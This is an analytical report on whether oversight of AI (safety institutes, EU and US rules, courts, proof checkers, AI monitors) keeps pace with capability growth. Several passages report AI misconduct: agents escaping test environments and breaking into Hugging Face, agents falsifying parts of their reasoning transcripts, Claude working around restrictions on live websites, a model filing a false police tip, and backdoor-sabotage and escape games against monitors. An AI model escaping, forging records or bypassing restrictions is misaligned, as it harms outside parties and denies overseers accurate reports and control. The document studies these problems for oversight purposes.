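Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

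| Stage | Position in December 2026 | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | November 2022 | 0 |
| 2. First serious challenge | 2026 at the latest | 4 at most |
| 3. Common standards, EU | August 2025, for general-purpose models | 3 |
| 3. Common standards, US | not yet | at least 4, right-censored |
| 4. Dedicated capacity | not yet at the scale of the work | at least 4, right-censored |
| 5. Routine competence | not shown | at least 4, right-censored |

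By July 2026, the British institute had warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable of hacking than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. A tester who pays for ten attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one who pays for 100 will almost certainly see it succeed. Officials who relied on the cheaper test may have accepted a reassuring result that they had no good way to check.

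*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. If we count binding rules but not voluntary guidance as a common standard, as we did for derivatives, the EU took three years to set one, faster than any earlier case except aviation and the year 2000 problem. This is generous, because the detailed guidance on how developers can comply is a voluntary code, and some of the technical standards the Act depends on are unfinished. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has also postponed the duties it imposes on high-risk uses, such as AI in schools and courts, to December 2027 and August 2028. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

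### Staff and money

DSIT, the British science and technology department, reported in its accounts for the year to March 2026 that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. If the institute started from nothing in November 2023, it added about 40 people a year. At that pace, its staff would grow by 40% in the next year and 29% in the year after. This estimate is rough because the institute inherited some researchers from an earlier taskforce and "over 100" is only a minimum. Growth may also have slowed, since Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still put the number at "over a hundred" in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

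Some of those people's knowledge will already be out of date. With the 15% turnover assumed in the earlier model of expertise, the institute would have needed about 50 recruits a year to reach 100 staff by March 2026. About 90 of those 100 could still check current models if the knowledge of another 10% of its experts went out of date each year, but only about 60 could if the rate were 50%.

Stein and colleagues' range for the American AI industry of 2024 was 100 to 2,000 public auditors. Britain's institute, which tests many of the same companies' models, is at the bottom of that range, and the industry has grown since. Narayan compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. By that standard the institute is well staffed, with about eight technical employees for each of the dozen or so models it tests in a year. But a model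 is more like a machine that thousands of mills have bought, and the institute does not inspect the organizations that use the models.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. Spread over three years, that would be £40 million a year, enough for 200 more technical staff if each cost £200,000 a year with overheads. But the institute also has to buy computing power for its tests, and it says the most informative tests may be expensive.

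A reorganisation could cancel some of the gain. When the government created a new department for business, science and trade in 2026, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such changes take 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of advanced models. He asked ministers to ensure the institute kept its momentum, Computer Weekly reported. A 2006 merger had already set back Britain's computer crime police.

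The American centre has lost its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). In June a House committee approved a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, an administration can reorganise the centre much as it likes.

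The three will report to two White House officials, one of whom is Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. His office was also behind the 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims at American leadership in AI and fewer barriers to developing it. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role of promoting and overseeing nuclear power. Such a conflict is a good reason to want the centre's tests published, though it does not prove that they are lenient.

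The SEC's loss of 18% of its staff in fiscal 2025 was part of a wider reduction that has also taken experts from other American agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) lists orders for large-scale job cuts and a new class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also ended a 90-year-old doctrine that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". They now have more AI to check and fewer specialists of every kind, though we can't tell from the cuts how many people who could judge AI have left, because the cuts cover the whole civil service.

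Outside government, the number of technical AI safety specialists has been growing by roughly a quarter a year. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time in the field in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Many of them work for AI developers, and most do research instead of checking particular models, so they are better seen as potential recruits for oversight bodies than as oversight capacity.

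National targets for AI workers can also be a misleading measure of oversight capacity. Singapore aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. But people who build or use AI cannot necessarily audit it, and companies will compete for those who can. Writing about the EU, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, takes deep expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

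### How quickly governments write rules

An independent analysis published in 2026 measured the lag between new AI capabilities and the rules that govern them. It covers six milestones, including ChatGPT, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the protein-prediction program AlphaFold 2, in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. For each of the 24 combinations, it records when the government first officially recognised the capability and when the first binding rule took effect, if these had happened. Lags that had not ended by the close of 2025 are counted as lasting at least until then.

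The analysis gives two medians for China's total lag, 10.2 months when it counts milestones separately and 31 months when it merges them. The difference probably comes from how it treats milestones that a single rule covers. China's lag was 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4, which came out 3.5 months later, so both lags end on the date when one set of rules for generative AI took effect. Counted separately, these are two of the shortest lags in the data, and merging milestones gives that one quick response less influence. The EU's median is between 32.1 and 62.2 months with separate milestones and at least 62 months with merged ones. The United States and Britain had too few binding rules by the end of 2025 to have a median.

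These figures measure when rules appeared, not whether regulators had the skill to apply them. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 counts as recognising ChatGPT 19 months before ChatGPT existed, when no regulator could have tested it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after its release, faster than any new AI law, because it could use its existing privacy powers. This speed doesn't show that its staff could judge how the model behaved. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same distinction in their comparison of AI policy in eight jurisdictions, scoring what governments have provided for on paper without estimating how well enforcement works.

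The analysis also concludes that AI adoption has grown about 3.5 times as fast as binding rules since 2023, but it seems to compare different periods. The share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold in 32 months, from 5.2% to 43.8%. The analysis's figure for rules, a 2.4-fold rise, matches the growth in US federal AI regulations from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, which took only one year. At these rates, adoption and the number of regulations both doubled about every ten months. By this measure, rules grew about as fast as adoption, though counting them gives a minor labelling rule the same weight as a major safety rule.

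### Powers and the people to use them

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the EU AI Act exempts research.

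The division of labour in the EU could slow enforcement. Suppose a Spanish company builds a travel-booking agent on an American model, and the agent leaks customers' card details. The AI Office is responsible for the model and a Spanish authority may be responsible for the agent, so they first have to work out which was at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make such disputes more likely.

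They also argue that the Act assumes a product's risks stay fairly stable after release. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had seen it only in Anthropic's offices would have judged it much too favourably.

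The US government has found strong powers over AI releases without passing a new law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Within weeks, however, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the tests cover or what counts as failing.

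Thirty days is a short time for a small staff to test a model. If four developers each release three generations a year, as Tarassenko's remark implies, testers who need the full 30 days for each model are busy 360 days a year. With any extra release, they would have to run two tests at once or cut one short. A government that can block a model but cannot test it thoroughly has to rely on the developer's own results, much as bank examiners relied on banks' own risk models.

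The British institute, by contrast, is short of legal power rather than staff, and it depends on access agreements with the main developers. It has tested more than 30 models under these agreements, but a developer that expected a damaging result might cooperate less. Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

### The courts

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law on fraud, negligence and contracts already covers most of the harm that AI can do, and that laws aimed at one technology tend to date quickly and favour the largest companies. For instance, someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can sue under existing defamation law. On this view, a legislature that is slow to pass AI laws is not necessarily failing. But relying on existing law makes the competence of judges more important, because they would have to apply old principles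 to evidence about how a model works. In the early DNA cases, good general rules for expert testimony did little without opposing experts.

Judges also have less room to defer to agencies than they used to. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens admitting, in an argument about emissions modelling in the 1980s, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, so federal judges must themselves settle more technical disputes about what a statute covers.

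The main proposal for AI evidence is Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025. For example, if a party showed the jury a program's reconstruction of a car crash with no expert witness to answer questions about it, the judge would have to apply the same test as for expert testimony, including whether the method is reliable and had enough data. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. A federal rule has to pass through several committees, the Supreme Court and Congress, so this one could not take effect before December 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release.

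The proposal would close a gap that otherwise lets a party avoid scrutiny by not calling its expert to testify. But it would give judges a duty without the knowledge to carry it out, as the Daubert standard did in 1993. The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, published an introduction to AI for them in 2023. The guide is a start on training, but it is weaker evidence of judges' competence than a test in which they had to spot a faulty model.

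### What overseers have found, and how late

Staff numbers and powers matter only if they lead to findings, and Britain's AI Security Institute does produce them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented results from two years of tests in areas including cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. The institute has also found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking through most of 2025, but that the gap for recent models is 4 to 7 months. Measuring this gap helps with planning, because it limits how long a safeguard that works only on a company's own servers can hold back a dangerous ability. In December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated company network, so its testers can at least recognise a serious capability when they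 have access to the model.

None of this shows what the testers miss. Outsiders also need to question them, which has not always been easy. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that, after almost two months, the institute had still not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested for its inquiry into AI and work. The date the institute then offered fell in a recess. This may have been just poor scheduling, but a body of about 100 specialists has little time to explain its work to Parliament.

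Incidents are a harder test of oversight because nobody has chosen in advance what to look for. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of its smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

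Anthropic's staff could see the records of their own tests, which is better access than most regulators have, and they still took two months to act. One case cannot establish a typical delay, and any average would be too low because it would leave out incidents that nobody has noticed. The delay matters because a model that made one such mistake a day would have made 60 before anyone acted, and by Tarassenko's count the developer would be halfway to its next generation of models. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That prevents this kind of accident, but its testers now see less of how a model behaves on the live internet, where customers will use it.

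## How far AI can do the overseers' checking

Bank supervisors who fell behind derivatives dealers had to hire and train more people. An institute that falls behind AI developers can also use AI to do some of the checking. If the AI checkers improve as fast as the systems they check, the long lags seen in earlier cases might not recur.

But the same progress creates more to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in AI research, defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap. Even a developer with excellent oversight tools may decide that using them costs too much.

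AI can help an overseer in three ways. It can speed up the checking while a person still makes the judgement, judge another AI's work, or write a proof that an ordinary program then checks.

### Faster reviewers

Suppose a reviewer spends ten hours on each incident, seven reading an agent's records and three deciding what to do. A tool that speeds up the reading tenfold cuts the total to 3.7 hours, so the reviewer can handle 2.7 times as many incidents. That gain would just about make up for the shortage in the earlier model of expertise, where a fast-moving field left a body with 46 up-to-date experts instead of 120. But even if the reading took no time, the reviewer could handle only 3.3 times as many incidents, because the three hours of deciding would remain.

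*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) therefore proposes making as many checks as possible mechanical and reserving human judgment for changes to important design decisions, on the grounds that these are rare. This works only if the number of such changes stays small. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and 1% need a human decision, people face ten decisions a day. At 50,000 changes a day, they face 500 unless the share falls.

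*The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that unaided human oversight of agents is mathematically bound to fail, because the range of things agents can do multiplies with every new agent and tool while a person's capacity stays fixed. That claim is too strong if overseers can set limits instead of following every action. A trader can make millions of different trades, but one limit on losses applies to all of them. The paper partly allows for this by recommending narrower limits on what agents can do, as well as better tools for overseers.

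### Proofs that nobody has read

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone told that they are 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust the source.

Proof checkers do the same for whole mathematical arguments. The author writes the proof in a computer language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. People who trust the rules and the kernel can therefore accept a proof without trusting its author or following the argument.

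Writing such proofs used to be very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The line counts exaggerate the difference because AI writes long-winded proofs. One AI proof of about 500,000 lines shrank to about 200,000 after pruning.

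On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The company's model Claude had helped find the proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean, so someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

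Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and got the same result, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. One checker took 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Sutherland ran the checkers with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. Claude's involvement in both matters less than it would in most audits, because the checkers were not AI and anyone with a large enough computer could rerun them.

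The checkers can have bugs too. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked to. Breitner's checker comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

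Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. Because Lean had certified the proof, mathematicians could trust the result before they understood it. None of the professions in the earlier cases had a comparable check. The judge in *Castro* had no program to reject a bad DNA match and had to rely on scientists who understood the test.

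### Proving the right statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they wanted. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

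A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because people would notice that they couldn't prove a false statement. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every bank with a negative number of customers is safe, which is trivially true because no such bank exists.

For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. In other cases, the statement is harder to check. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could have assumed so. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends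 on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes working with a company called Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries using Claude. The libraries came from a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether they crash. Such tests can't try every input, because even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, but a proof can cover every input up to a set size. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

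The proofs show, for example, that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, but not that the library does what its users want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, the work of stating exactly what a program should do. Their company sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the examples from mathematics support it.

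An AI regulator could ask for a proof that the software confining an agent never lets it write outside one folder, but not yet for a proof that the agent never misleads its users, because nobody knows how to state that precisely enough for a proof checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much oversight is open-ended, such as deciding whether a bank's plan for a crisis is good enough. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it can do this work.

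### Weaker models watching stronger ones

AI can help overseers assess open-ended work only by making judgements itself. The newest model is usually the one people have least reason to trust, so a weaker but more trusted model may have to monitor it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with games between a Guard, which tries to catch or contain its opponent, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with something. They rated the models in each role with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

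p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which comes from people choosing between models' answers.

They also calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. The last column shows the chance that the whole chain succeeds when the strongest model's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

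| Game | The Guard's task | As general ratings rise | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after reading a debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor looks for hidden sabotage in a program | Saboteurs improve faster than auditors | 10.0% |
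| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

Larger gaps lower these chances. Adding steps to the chain makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general rating and neither role has an advantage. With a 400-point gap, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard an advantage worth 400 points, the whole chain succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Adding steps therefore helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the chance of success.

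These percentages don't predict how often real monitoring will fail. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the escapes were role-played with another AI as referee, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The more capable saboteurs did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. The experiments do suggest overseers should choose tasks that favour the checker. A judge with two opposing debaters did much better than an auditor with only the code, much as American courts did better when both sides had a scientist.

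Newer results come mostly from developers' own tests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, which is easier than catching one that hides its intentions. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* listed another goal as complete: building an automated system that finds ways past the company's safeguards at least as well as all the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. The system was ready almost three months before the deadline, but Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself.

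### What monitors can see

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models, which keeps the gap in ability between monitor and agent small, but the monitor may share the agent's flaws. Outsiders who rely on the monitor's reports would be in much the same position as bank examiners who relied on banks' own risk models. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer to test whether monitors cover every use, catch rogue agents and deserve trust.

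An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why coverage matters. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. METR also had no access to the main model involved. AI could have read the transcripts quickly, but doing so would not have given the investigators access to the model.

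Written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

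The team used to aim at a full account of how models work, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has gone better than seeking a full account. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on tools for doing this, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

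The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. This weakens the case that checkers will improve along with the systems they check, because a more capable monitor helps little if the evidence it reads becomes less informative.

### People who rely on the tools

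A person can review an AI checker's conclusions, but people tend to accept what an automated system suggests, a habit called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

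Relying on a tool may also weaken the skills people need when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If overseers lose skills in the same way, fewer will be able to check current work even if nobody leaves.

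In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. They want overseers to have training, time and the ability to intervene, and they judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. By that measure, having a person sign every AI report achieves little if the signer has two minutes to read each one. An agency could test this by planting errors in the reports and counting how many its staff catch.

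### Delegation and administrative law

Governments could go further and let AI make some decisions about oversight. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares this with how the US Congress gives power to expert agencies. Administrative law keeps some control over agencies, even though they know more about their fields than Congress and the courts do, and may drift from their purpose or come to serve the industries they regulate.

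Courts review technical decisions partly by checking procedure. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo would put similar conditions on AI. It would have a limited task and a clear principle to follow, it would have to give its true reasons, and the public would have a chance to object. For instance, an AI could work out how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable official could accept or reject the answer. People might keep closer control of the most serious decisions, such as those about using autonomous AI in war.

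The case for delegation is that refusing expert help has drawbacks too. If Congress did all its agencies' work itself, it could no longer function as a legislature. Researchers may also eventually be able to inspect an AI's reasons more closely than an official's. The case against delegation is that people may be unable to tell whether an AI's decisions serve their interests, and may not accept its authority even if the decisions do.

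The comparison with agencies is weakest when it comes to giving reasons for decisions. Officials leave records, can testify under oath and sometimes expose their colleagues. An AI can write a convincing explanation that leaves out what drove its decision, and monitors are not yet reliable enough to rule this out. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, while an agency's staff can disagree. The safeguards also take time. A rule with a 60-day public comment period takes at least 60 days, even if an AI drafts it in a minute.

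### Which delays AI could shorten

AI can probably help people seriously challenge specialists' work sooner. The first such challenge came late in derivatives and police computing, where few people were able to make one. Automated testing would let more people do so, provided they have access to the system.

AI is likely to have less effect on common standards. It can draft rules and sort public comments, but legislators and companies still have to agree on what the rules should require. A tool for reading contracts would not have made Congress act sooner on GAO's warning about derivatives dealers. The main exception is properties that people can state precisely, because a standard could require a proof and name the proof checkers that must accept it.

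AI would let dedicated oversight teams use fewer people for reading and routine testing, but they would still need money, computers, legal powers and staff who know when to doubt the tools. Even getting a powerful enough computer can be a problem. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend one with 96 processor cores.

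AI could save the most time in reaching routine competence. Nobody can date when several of the earlier professions reached it, because nobody measured how well they checked. AI could produce thousands of test cases with known faults far more cheaply than people can, and regulators could use them to score both their staff and their monitors. A good score would still be little evidence that they could catch kinds of fault nobody had thought to plant.

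## Forecasting whether oversight keeps pace with AI

Oversight will keep pace with AI only if overseers become competent before AI begins to do work they can no longer check. The lags in the historical cases give a rough estimate of when overseers will become competent. When AI will begin to do work they can't check depends on how fast it is improving, and the main measures of how long a task AI can now complete differ by more than a factor of ten.

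### METR's time horizons

METR, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

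In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and that models usually finish several times faster. The model has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might have needed much less time.

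In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, METR's Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though the uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 5 hours to 40, or three doublings, in about ten months. The 5-hour and 40-hour figures come from different sets of tasks,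 so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit the reported rate.

The rate at which the horizons double is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so even this error would make little difference to a forecast measured in years. A bias that ErnestScribbler could not test might matter more, because the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its most skilled people.

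Doublings are a useful unit for comparing AI with institutions over a few years. The proposed American rule on AI evidence, for example, will not take effect until at least 28 months after publication. At the current rate, the horizon would double almost eight times in that period.

The same arithmetic becomes meaningless over decades. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, so a horizon of 40 hours in 2026 would become 400 hours in 2027 and more than 200 million years of one person's work by 2036. Nobody could time a person on such a task, and METR already relies on estimates for some of its tasks. Growth could also level off. METR has seen no sign of this, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

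The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

It is also unclear how long a horizon full automation would require. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an AI developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon needed for this, at 80% success, from three years to one because a new model was so impressive. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were questioning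 whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone.

### AI on everyday work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most work is messier. OpenAI therefore tracks how its agents do on tasks its researchers give them. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure.

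Odds are a better guide to future progress than the success rate, which can't exceed 100% and so can't keep doubling. In seven months, the success rate doubled from 23% to 46%, which means the odds of success rose from 0.30 (23 successes to 77 failures) to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9. Another rise of that size would bring the success rate to 71% by May 2027.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. The September edition, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

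*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. If the gap keeps growing, benchmarks will become a worse guide to when AI can do real jobs.

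But four months is a short period for judging a trend. Critics have also objected that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success.

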